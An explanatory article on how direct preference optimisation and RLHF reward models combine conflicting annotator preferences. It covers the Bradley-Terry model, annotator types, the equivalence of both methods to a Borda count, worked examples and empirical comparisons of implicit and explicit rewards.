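# Direct preference optimisation and the single reward model when annotators disagree

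## How human comparisons train a model, and where disagreement enters

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a large language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Researchers introduced it in 2023 as a shorter version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers use the judgements to build a separate scoring network, the reward model, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model on the judgements directly. Both procedures assume that a single scale of quality, common to everybody, lies behind the judgements. But people often want different things from a chatbot, so the one model that training produces is a compromise, usually one that nobody chose deliberately. Whether DPO or another change to the training objective leads to a better compromise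 than RLHF depends first on what the judgements contain and how training turns them into scores.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers begin with a model trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that developers usually stop collecting such answers because they are expensive to write and because there is seldom one correct answer for qualities such as tone or creativity. Most people can still say which of two drafts they like better. The fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy, where a policy is the rule that gives each possible response its probability. Later training starts from the reference policy and stays near it.

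Next, developers sample two responses to a prompt and show them to an annotator, a person who marks the preferred one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model's response names Jacob Zuma, while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator chose the second. The training data records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Developers usually discard the annotator's identity at this point and pool the choices of thousands of people.

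The reward model has to turn that pool into scores. Developers normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator picks response y over response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

p(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function. A response has an even chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, a 73% chance when it leads by 1, and a 95% chance when it leads by 3. Adding a parameter b, to give σ(b(r(y) − r(y′))), lets annotators differ in how closely their choices follow their scores. As b rises from zero, an annotator goes from choosing at random to nearly always picking the response they score higher. Below, b is 1 unless stated otherwise.

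The reward model is typically a pretrained language model whose final layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all comparisons. The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the sum unchanged, and the model's zero point is arbitrary.

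In the last stage the language model trains against these scores. The objective is the average score of its responses minus a penalty, beta times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) between the new policy and the reference policy. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd responses that the reward model overrates. The objective has an exact solution:

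π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / beta)

A lead of one point multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats training on human feedback as a kind of voting, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that when the penalty is light, a small error in how the reward model combines people's views can cause a large shift in what the language model produces. DPO starts from this same solution and solves it for the reward.

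### How much annotators disagree, and why

The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement. When two responses have close scores, it predicts that annotators will split, and it treats the split as chance, so any annotator might have chosen either response. A divided vote is therefore evidence against the model only if individual annotators differ consistently, with one steadily leaning one way and another steadily leaning the other.

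*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators often disagree about which response is better. The researchers recovered the individual labels behind two widely used datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Annotators chose different winners in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to identify the causes. Length came up in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth of each. Factual errors or broken output, which one annotator might notice and another miss, came up in 14% and 24%. These causes are the researchers' interpretation of a modest number of pairs, but a preference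 for short answers is a matter of taste, not carelessness. They also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the same data and found that the gap between the two responses' scores was about as large on disputed pairs as on agreed ones.

Individual annotators' choices give more direct evidence. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared the output of reasoning models with that of their non-reasoning counterparts. They barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, averaged 0.070. Still, one annotator chose the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most dimensions, while another chose them 30% of the time for engagement and 36.7% overall. The two seem to weigh the same qualities differently, and the researchers interpret the results this way too, but a contrast between two annotators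 is suggestive at best.

The choice of annotators can matter too. In *Whose Gold?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Jha (2026) compared MultiPref's two pools of annotators, ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts. On the 2,885 pairs where each pool's two annotators agreed with each other, the pools gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Some of these reversals would occur even if both pools came from one population, because two people can agree by chance. The six models in the dataset also ranked in the same order under either pool's labels. Jha suspects that the differences would still affect reward models, because they train on individual pairs, but did not test this.

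*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, collected preferences from 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India on responses to everyday chatbot prompts. The researchers wrote the responses to differ in values, for example a religious and a secular reply to someone grieving. Within every country, preferences varied widely on both value dimensions the team analysed. When 21 language models generated their own responses to the same prompts, a set of four contained no response with traditional or survival-oriented values in 60–80% of cases. Annotators cannot disagree about responses they never see, so ordinary preference datasets probably understate how far people differ.

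Other measurements point the opposite way, because people are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. A good part of the disagreement between annotators must then come from this inconsistency within each annotator.

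Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no opinion and choose only because the form requires it, while others make up a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. Some apparent conflicts arise because annotators interpret the question differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. When the researchers dropped highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Unbiased noise would mostly cancel out, so the inconsistent answers seem to lean in particular directions, although the filter also changes who remains in the sample. If they are right, a method that faithfully represents disagreement would partly represent views that nobody holds.

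### Types of annotator and the pooled win rate

The theory mostly sets that worry aside and studies the clean case, in which each annotator has stable scores and the scores differ from person to person. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, sort annotators into types. Everyone of a given type scores responses alike and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. With the labels in one anonymous pool, the quantity that training can observe is the pooled win rate, the average of the types' choice probabilities:

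p(y over y′) = Σ w_u · σ(r_u(y) − r_u(y′))

where r_u is the score that type u gives and w_u is that type's share of the population. An annotator's type is what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context: it affects the label but is not among the reward model's inputs.

A small example of Shirali and colleagues makes the difficulty concrete. Two equally large groups score three responses.

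| Two-group example | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Group A picks y1 over y2 with probability σ(5), or 0.993, and group B with probability σ(−6), or 0.002, so y1's pooled win rate over y2 is 0.498. The same calculation gives y2 a pooled win rate of 0.520 over y3, and y1 a pooled win rate of 0.575 over y3.

Suppose a single set of scores produced these win rates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The first win rate then puts y1 below y2 by 0.008, and the second puts y2 above y3 by 0.082. So y1 must be about 0.073 above y3 and should beat it 51.8% of the time, but it actually wins 57.5%. No three scores can reproduce all three win rates, even though each group's preferences fit the model exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry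 models need not be a Bradley-Terry model. They use an equivalent test, which compares the product of the win rates around a cycle of three responses in one direction with the product in the other.

The problem comes from the logistic function, which flattens out at the ends. A preference of 6 points raises the choice probability hardly more than a preference of 4, so the average of two groups' probabilities differs from the probability for their average score. More data does not help, because it only makes the estimates of the pooled win rates more precise. Fitting still returns the scores that come closest to matching those rates, and those scores combine the two groups' preferences whether or not anyone thinks of them that way.

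Some mixtures do pass the test. In a second example from the same paper, three groups of equal size score summaries by length. One group strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers a length in between.

| Summary-length example | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
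| Average | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

Short and long mirror each other here, so a single set of scores reproduces the pooled win rates exactly. A reward model could fit such data without any visible error, so a good fit does not show that the annotators agree.

### What the compromise should be

Calling a compromise biased means comparing it with some idea of the right one, and there are several such ideas. In an example Shirali and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, 90% of the population score one response at 0.5 and another at 1, a mild preference for the second. The other 10% also score the first at 0.5, but they find the second offensive and score it at −10.

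The first response has the higher average reward, the mean of the annotators' own scores, at 0.5 against −0.1 for the second. The second is the majority winner, the response that beats every other head to head, with about 56% of pooled comparisons. A rule that protects the worst-off group, here the tenth of annotators whom the second response offends, selects the first. Under proportional representation, the policy gives each camp its share, so the second response would appear about nine times in ten, including to the people it offends.

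The same conflict can arise outside invented numerical examples like this one. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their pooled choices makes the assistant mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need it.

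Much of the theoretical work on DPO and disagreement judges methods by average reward, partly because it takes the strength of preferences into account. This is also the feature most open to criticism. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator's comparisons reveal only the product of b and the score differences, so a person who chooses very consistently can't be distinguished from one who cares a great deal, and the average gives both the same extra weight. Shirali and colleagues defend the average against rules that maximise the worst-off group's score, arguing that such rules depend on the arbitrary zero point of each type's scores. Liu and colleagues regard the choice between an average, a subgroup's utility, a personal utility and a more robust aggregate as the central open question for statisticians in this area.

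Average reward does at least give a definite answer in both examples. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, so all three responses are equally likely before training, and beta is 1. In the two-group example, the best policy for the average reward gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of about 0.307, 0.506 and 0.186. For the summaries, it gives short, medium and long probabilities of about 0.368, 0.264 and 0.368. Medium gets roughly a quarter only because the penalty keeps the policy near its uniform starting point, and a smaller beta would push its probability towards zero.

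## What DPO removes from the process and what it keeps

The best policies for the two examples came from scores that developers never see, because developers have data only on choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to turn those choices into a policy in a single training stage. Only one step of its short derivation concerns annotators.

### From the penalised objective to a loss

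The derivation begins with the objective of RLHF's last stage, the average score minus the penalty for drifting. In symbols, the policy π should maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL(π ‖ π_ref) is Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), and both sums run over every possible response. The exact solution, this time with its constant written out, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

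where Z, the normalising constant, is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / beta) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, solve this formula for π_ref and put the result into the objective, which becomes

beta · log Z − beta · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

Nobody can use the formula for π* directly, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. RLHF instead approximates π* by trial and error, usually with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

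Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(y) = beta · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + beta · log Z

So a response's score is beta times the log of the factor by which ideal training changes its probability, plus a constant that all responses to the prompt share. When we subtract the score of another response y′, the constant cancels:

r(y) − r(y′) = beta · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) − beta · log(π*(y′) / π_ref(y′))

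The intractable sum has gone, and everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute for any given text.

Up to here the argument is pure algebra and holds for any scores whatever, including the average reward of a divided population. The assumption about people enters with the next step. Rafailov and colleagues suppose that the scores the policy should maximise are also the scores that produced the labels, through the Bradley-Terry model. One function r does both jobs, so the score difference can go straight into the formula for the win rate:

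p(y over y′) = σ(beta · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) − beta · log(π*(y′) / π_ref(y′)))

The loss follows by maximum likelihood, as it does for a reward model. Put the model in training, π, in the place of the unknown π*, and minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(beta · log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − beta · log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)))

The DPO loss is the loss for fitting a reward model, with beta · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) in place of r(y). This expression is the implicit reward. Anyone who has both the trained model and the reference policy can compute it for any response, without a separate reward network.

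Suppose training doubles one response's probability and halves its rival's. With beta at 1, the first response's implicit reward is then higher by log 4, about 1.39, which predicts that annotators will choose it 80% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the same change predicts a win rate of only 53%. To predict 80% at that setting, the ratio between the two probabilities has to shift by a factor of about a million.

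Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The size of the step depends on the chance the model gives to the opposite choice, so a comparison the model already predicts with confidence has almost no effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

### The same steps with several types of annotator

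Shirali and colleagues repeat the derivation for a population made up of types. The objective now contains the average reward, Σ w_u · r_u(y), and the algebra goes through as before. The policy that is best for the average reward satisfies

Σ w_u · (r_u(y) − r_u(y′)) = beta · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) − beta · log(π*(y′) / π_ref(y′))

The next step, putting the policy's probabilities into the likelihood, fails because it gives the logistic function of the mean difference, σ(Σ w_u · (r_u(y) − r_u(y′))), whereas the pooled win rate is the mean of the annotator types' logistic functions, Σ w_u · σ(r_u(y) − r_u(y′)). DPO arrives at the best policy only to the extent that these two values are close.

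The pooled win rate can differ from the one implied by the average reward, as it does for the short and medium summaries. Short's reward minus medium's is −1 for groups A and C and 3 for group B, so A and C each choose short with probability 0.269 and B with probability 0.953. The pooled win rate for short is 0.497. The mean reward difference is 1/3, and the logistic of 1/3 is 0.583. A policy that was best for the average reward would therefore imply that short wins 58.3% of comparisons, but it wins slightly fewer than half.

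DPO fits the pooled win rates. If short wins a share p of its comparisons with medium and the model currently predicts q, the steps in favour of short carry a total weight of p(1 − q) and those in favour of medium carry (1 − p)q. These balance only when q equals p. In this example a single set of scores can match all the pooled win rates, so q settles at 0.497. The implicit reward of short is then 0.013 below that of medium, although its average reward is 0.333 higher. With beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO makes short marginally less likely than medium, while the best policy makes it about 1.4 times as likely.

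Much of the strength of group B's preference is lost because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large leads. If B's lead for short doubled from 3 to 6, the average lead would rise from 0.33 to 1.33, but the pooled win rate would only go from 0.497 to 0.512. The problem nearly vanishes for mild preferences, since the logistic function is close to a straight line around zero. If every score in the example were a tenth as large, the pooled win rate would be 0.5082 and the logistic of the mean lead 0.5083. The damage therefore depends on how strong people's opinions are as well as on whether they conflict. It also depends on b, because sharper choices push annotators towards the flat ends of the curve.

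### Having an implicit reward is not the problem

Every policy has an implicit reward, provided it gives some probability to each response that the reference policy can produce. The implicit reward is therefore not itself to blame, even though it seems to impose one scale of quality on everyone. For any such policy π, we can treat beta · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as a score. Putting that score into the formula for the optimal policy returns π, with Z equal to 1. Shirali and colleagues accordingly define a policy's induced reward, their name for the implicit reward, as the reward for which that policy is optimal.

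A policy has an implicit reward whether the compromise it makes between annotators is fair or unfair. In the summary example, the policy that is best for the average reward has implicit rewards of 0.099, −0.234 and 0.099 for short, medium and long. These are the average rewards, each reduced by 1.234. A model that ignored the annotators and stayed at the reference policy would have an implicit reward of zero for every response. A policy that reserved a tenth of its output for a tenth of the population would also have an implicit reward, even though no annotator holds those scores.

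Conversely, Rafailov and colleagues prove that any scores the Bradley-Terry model can use are, after a shift of the zero point, the implicit reward of some policy. Writing the reward in terms of the policy therefore does not rule out any pattern of preferences that a separate reward model could represent.

The bias comes from the assumption that one reward function r generated every label, which treats even a split between two groups with firm, opposing preferences as chance. Replacing DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward network would not remove the bias, because the usual network learns from the same pooled labels under the same assumption.

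### When a reward model would give the same policy

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) rewrite the DPO loss in terms of the implicit reward and obtain, term for term, the loss for fitting a reward model. The same scores r* therefore minimise both losses. DPO ends at the policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r*(y) / beta), which is also where reinforcement learning ends if it maximises r* under the same penalty.

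The proof requires both methods to use the same comparisons and the same beta. The policy must be able to give each response any probability, and the reward model any score, without a change to one response affecting another. The optimisation must reach its best point. Gölz and colleagues also assume that every response wins at least once against each of the others, because a response that never lost would get an infinite score. The proof only changes variables in the loss, so it holds however people produced the labels, even if annotators disagree.

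In the ideal case, then, dropping the reward model changes nothing for a divided population. A reward model fitted to the summary data would also score short 0.013 below medium. Both methods rank responses by their Borda count, the average win rate against the alternatives in the data. Gölz and colleagues note that both generally fail to find the policy with the highest average utility.

Papers often use the letter beta for both the penalty weight and b, the sharpness of annotators' choices, which causes some confusion. The two are unrelated, since developers choose the penalty weight and b describes how annotators behave. The equivalence holds for any value of b.

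### How the two methods part in trained networks

Real models do not meet these conditions. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so changing the probability of one response always changes others. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study the consequences when everyone shares the same true scores and the data are unlimited, so disagreement cannot be the cause. They prove that DPO picks the closest approximation to the true scores that the network can express, and that which approximation counts as closest depends on how often each pair appeared in the comparisons.

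Their smallest example has three responses with true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable parameter, θ. The probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so making the first response more likely makes the second, which is the best, less likely. If the probabilities start equal and nearly all comparisons set the first response against the third, annotators tend to prefer the first, and DPO increases θ until the implicit rewards are one point apart, like the true scores. With beta at 1, the probabilities come out at about 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The best response is now the least likely, and the average score has fallen from 2 to about 1.85. If most comparisons had set the first response against the second, DPO would have moved towards the best response instead. RLHF avoids this problem, provided its reward model is accurate, because its second stage uses the average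 score over everything the policy produces.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, that adds a correction term for each training response to account for what the policy cannot express. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of chatbot comparisons, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard exam questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. These results fit the theory, but they do not show how RLHF would have performed, because the tests covered only methods that skip the reward model.

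The two methods also require a network to learn different things. A reward model only has to approximate one score for a finished response. DPO's policy has to spread the same information over every word choice, combined with the reference policy's probabilities. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives a case where DPO misses the best policy the network can represent, even with perfect optimisation. This difference may be why developers can often manage with a small reward model but not with a small policy.

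The most direct way to compare the two kinds of reward is to test how well each ranks pairs of responses that it did not see in training. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained reward models and DPO models on the same data, starting from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training source, the two did about equally well, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other sources, it was ahead in more than 90%, by 3% on average and 7% at most. Among the exceptions was a 2-billion-parameter model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. It did better with the implicit reward on a standard benchmark for reward models.

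Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, have since found a likely cause. They trained both kinds of reward from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), with the same data and loss. After training on UltraFeedback, the average accuracies were as follows.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
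| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. An explicit reward model scores a response using the network's internal representation of the whole text, which mostly captures meaning. The implicit reward adds up the log probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). Raising the probability of the tokens in a preferred answer lowers the probability of alternatives in the same positions, which may include synonyms. In one controlled test, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the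 implicit reward got about 2% right, preferring the reworded disagreement almost every time.

They also tested a rival explanation, that DPO is harder because its policy must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to tell whether a list of points in a network forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point once and is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, even though its language model could not generate a single correct cycle, so recognising good answers here did not depend on being able to write them.

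In the third row of the table, however, the implicit reward did better on maths and code after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The size of the gap on familiar data seems to depend on the set-up. On UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues found differences of less than 3 points where Razin and colleagues found more than 10. Lin's team had tuned the settings of both methods on that dataset, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

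Neither finding directly concerns disagreement between people. GPT-4 chose the winners in UltraFeedback, so the gap appears even when one model supplies all the labels. This gap adds to the bias that DPO shares with reward models. If annotators disagree, the result suggests that DPO may apply its compromise less evenly, favouring one of two answers with the same meaning because of its wording, but neither team tested this.

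### What leaving out the reward network gains

Despite these drawbacks, DPO saves computation by removing RLHF's second stage, in which the model must keep generating text for the reward model to score. This loop takes most of the computation in RLHF, and Gopalan and colleagues add that developers have to tune several sensitive settings and guard against responses that exploit the scorer. Lin and colleagues report that training a 7-billion-parameter reward model took 36 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and that DPO took about twice as long because it went through the data twice. DPO still takes less computation overall because no second stage follows it. *GIFT* (2025), which combines DPO with other training methods, also mentions DPO's lower memory use.

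DPO is also more stable to train than PPO. PPO's updates are noisy unless it has an estimate of how well the reference policy would score on each prompt, which developers usually train another network to provide. Rafailov and colleagues show that the quantity being estimated is beta · log Z, the constant that cancels in DPO's derivation. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise lists simpler implementation and steadier training as DPO's advantages.

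The original experiments give some support. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. At every distance from the reference policy, DPO got a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's own scores. In that case PPO's shortfall must have come from the optimisation, because the reward was correct. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output better than human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. On news articles, which were not in the training data for either method, the figures were 36% and 26%. The last result seems at odds with the weak generalisation of the implicit reward, but ranking other models' responses and writing good ones are different skills. The experiments are from 2023 and used models of at most 6 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues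 cite later work arguing that DPO usually does worse than RLHF on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can badly affect the policy. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, since it learns from a fixed set of responses and never searches for new ones. Its implicit reward can still be wrong, and the policy then has the same errors. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in dialogue quality late in training and asked whether it was a form of reward over-optimisation, but did not settle the question.

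Without a reward model, DPO also has less data to learn from. A reward model can grade any response to any prompt, as *GIFT* points out, while DPO can use only prompts for which somebody has compared two answers. To include the views of a group that the original data left out, developers need new comparisons from that group under either method. But a reward model trained on those comparisons can then grade responses to many unlabelled prompts.

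Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to compare DPO's summaries of Reddit posts with PPO's, and the raters chose DPO's 58% of the time. When two raters judged the same pair, they agreed in 65% of cases. The 58% figure pools all the raters' choices, so it could be the same whether or not a minority consistently preferred PPO's summaries.

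## How DPO and reward models combine conflicting preferences

DPO and ordinary reward models both settle disagreements between annotators by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. In training, a response's average win rate replaces the points. Developers did not choose this rule deliberately; it follows mathematically from the logistic loss.

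### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take a single prompt, and let D(y) be the sampling distribution, which gives how often response y turns up when developers draw responses to compare. Then

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) · p(y over z)

where the sum runs over every response z, and a response has a win rate of one half against itself. With unlimited data, the loss for this prompt is

−Σ Σ D(y) · D(z) · p(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

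where r is the reward model's score or, in DPO, the implicit reward. At the minimum, a small change to the score of any one response leaves the loss flat. The slope with respect to r(y) works out as

D(y) · Σ D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y over z)]

The bracket contains the predicted win rate of y over z minus the observed one. Setting the slope to zero gives

Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

So the fitted scores have to get each response's average win rate right, but they can be wrong about every individual pair.

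The ranking follows from this equation. If f(t) = Σ D(z) · σ(t − r(z)), the left-hand side is f(r(y)). The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, because each of its terms does. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The two-group example shows how the errors cancel. When all three responses appear equally often, the fitted scores of y1, y2 and y3 are about 0.097, 0.030 and −0.127.

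| Pair | Observed win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 0.498 | 0.517 |
| y1 over y3 | 0.575 | 0.556 |
| y2 over y3 | 0.520 | 0.539 |

Every prediction is off by 0.019, but for each of y1, y2 and y3, the two predicted win rates add up to the same total as the two observed ones.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating the players in a tournament. Zermelo and most of those who rediscovered it assumed that one set of scores had produced the results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the ranking result to RLHF and to annotators who differ, where that assumption is false. They also covered the case in which some response never loses. A small penalty on large scores then keeps that response's score finite without changing the order.

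The proof requires every response to have its own score. A real network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so the guarantee can fail. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. For some populations of annotators, the fitted model ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less. Fitting favours parameters that suit most of the comparisons, and a pair on which everyone agrees may have little effect on them.

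The theory predicts the outcome well, at least in small experiments. Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered responses from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, each response's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made the utility either double the number or zero. The average utility still rises steadily, so the responses near 1 are the best. But the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because half the time these responses lose to everything below 0.8. The fitted scores followed the Borda count closely.

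Shirali and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DPO's policy, that with enough data the ratio π(y) / π_ref(y) ranks responses by their Borda counts. The probability of the response with the highest count rises by the largest factor, though that response may still be less likely than one the reference policy strongly favoured. They tested this with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types of annotator, whose favourites lay at a central position and ten places to either side. The best policy for the average reward favoured the outer positions, while DPO favoured the centre.

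Borda count fixes only the order of the implicit rewards. The distances between them depend on f, and therefore on all the other responses in the comparisons. When the rewards are close together, a difference of 0.01 in Borda count becomes about 0.04 in implicit reward, but the same difference produces a much larger gap when a response wins nearly all its comparisons.

### The middling summary and the shifting winner

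In the summary-length example, the medium length has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Computing the count separately for each group shows why.

| Borda count, equal sampling | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.262 | 0.426 | 0.812 |
| Group B | 0.812 | 0.426 | 0.262 |
| Group C | 0.423 | 0.654 | 0.423 |
| All annotators | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Because the logistic curve flattens, group B's count for short summaries could not exceed 0.833 even if the group valued them a thousand times as much. Medium summaries do acceptably with every group. Group C decides the result, although its preference is only 1 point strong.

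With beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO gives short, medium and long probabilities of about 33.2%, 33.6% and 33.2%, whereas the best policy gives medium only 26.4%. The gap grows as the penalty weakens. At a beta of 0.1, DPO produces medium 36% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the best policy. At 0.01, DPO produces it 64% of the time.

In the two-group example, the response that DPO favours depends on the sampling distribution. Suppose that y1 and y2 appear equally often and y3 is rare. When y3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the Borda counts of y1 and y2 are 0.5005 and 0.5014, so DPO favours y2, which has the best average reward. At 4%, the counts are 0.5020 and 0.5018, so DPO favours y1. The switch comes at about 3.7%. Response y1 beats y3 more often than y2 does, so increasing y3's share raises y1's count more. Both groups' preferences and the best policy stay the same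 throughout.

In this example, a pooled majority prefers y2 to y1, y2 to y3 and y1 to y3, which is also the order of the average rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that there are cases like this, in which the fitted scores put the responses in a different order even though the majority agrees with the average on every pair.

DPO's ranking also depends on b, which sets how closely annotators follow their own scores. Under equal sampling, DPO ranks y1 first when b is 1. When b is one half, the Borda counts are 0.513 for y1 and 0.523 for y2, so DPO ranks y2, the best response, first. Noisier annotators produce a better ranking here because their choice probabilities stay away from the flat ends of the logistic curve.

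Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals each beats by majority. In the two-group example, Copeland's rule puts y2 first. In the summary example, the medium summary narrowly beats both of the others, so it still wins.

### Why the choice of comparisons matters

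More data would not stop the winner from shifting, because the weights D(z) stay in the loss however many labels are collected. All the figures above already use the exact win rates, which a developer would have after collecting infinitely many labels. Shirali and colleagues stress that the dependence on these weights persists even when the data cover every possible response.

In the summary example, by contrast, the ranking is the same whichever pairs annotators see most, because a single set of scores fits the pooled win rates exactly. But that ranking is wrong when judged by average reward, so a ranking that stays the same when pairs are sampled differently is no better evidence that annotators agree than a good fit is.

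In practice, the language models that write the candidate responses determine the sampling distribution. Halpern and colleagues note that these models tend to express one answer in many slightly different ways. Each paraphrase in the data increases how often other responses are compared against that answer. In the two-group example with y3 at 2%, adding one paraphrase of y3 and sampling it as often as y3 raises their combined share to about 3.9%, which is enough to switch DPO's preference from y2 to y1.

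A remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang weights each response by how much of the surrounding space of possible responses it represents, so near-duplicates share the weight of their region. The weights depend on how developers choose to measure the similarity between two texts. The remedy also doesn't change the rest of the rule, so a lone middling response would keep its advantage.

Shirali and colleagues used public opinion surveys to check whether such reversals occur outside constructed examples. They took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and inferred each group's score for each answer with a standard choice model. Changing the sampling distribution, without removing any answer completely, could change the Borda order in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136 of those.

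In half of the cases where the order could change, a total variation distance of less than 0.23 from equal sampling was enough, meaning that less than 23% of the sampling probability had to move from some answers to others. Shirali and colleagues call this a modest change, but for a question with four answers, 23% is nearly the whole share of one answer. In four-fifths of the questions, no reweighting changed the order.

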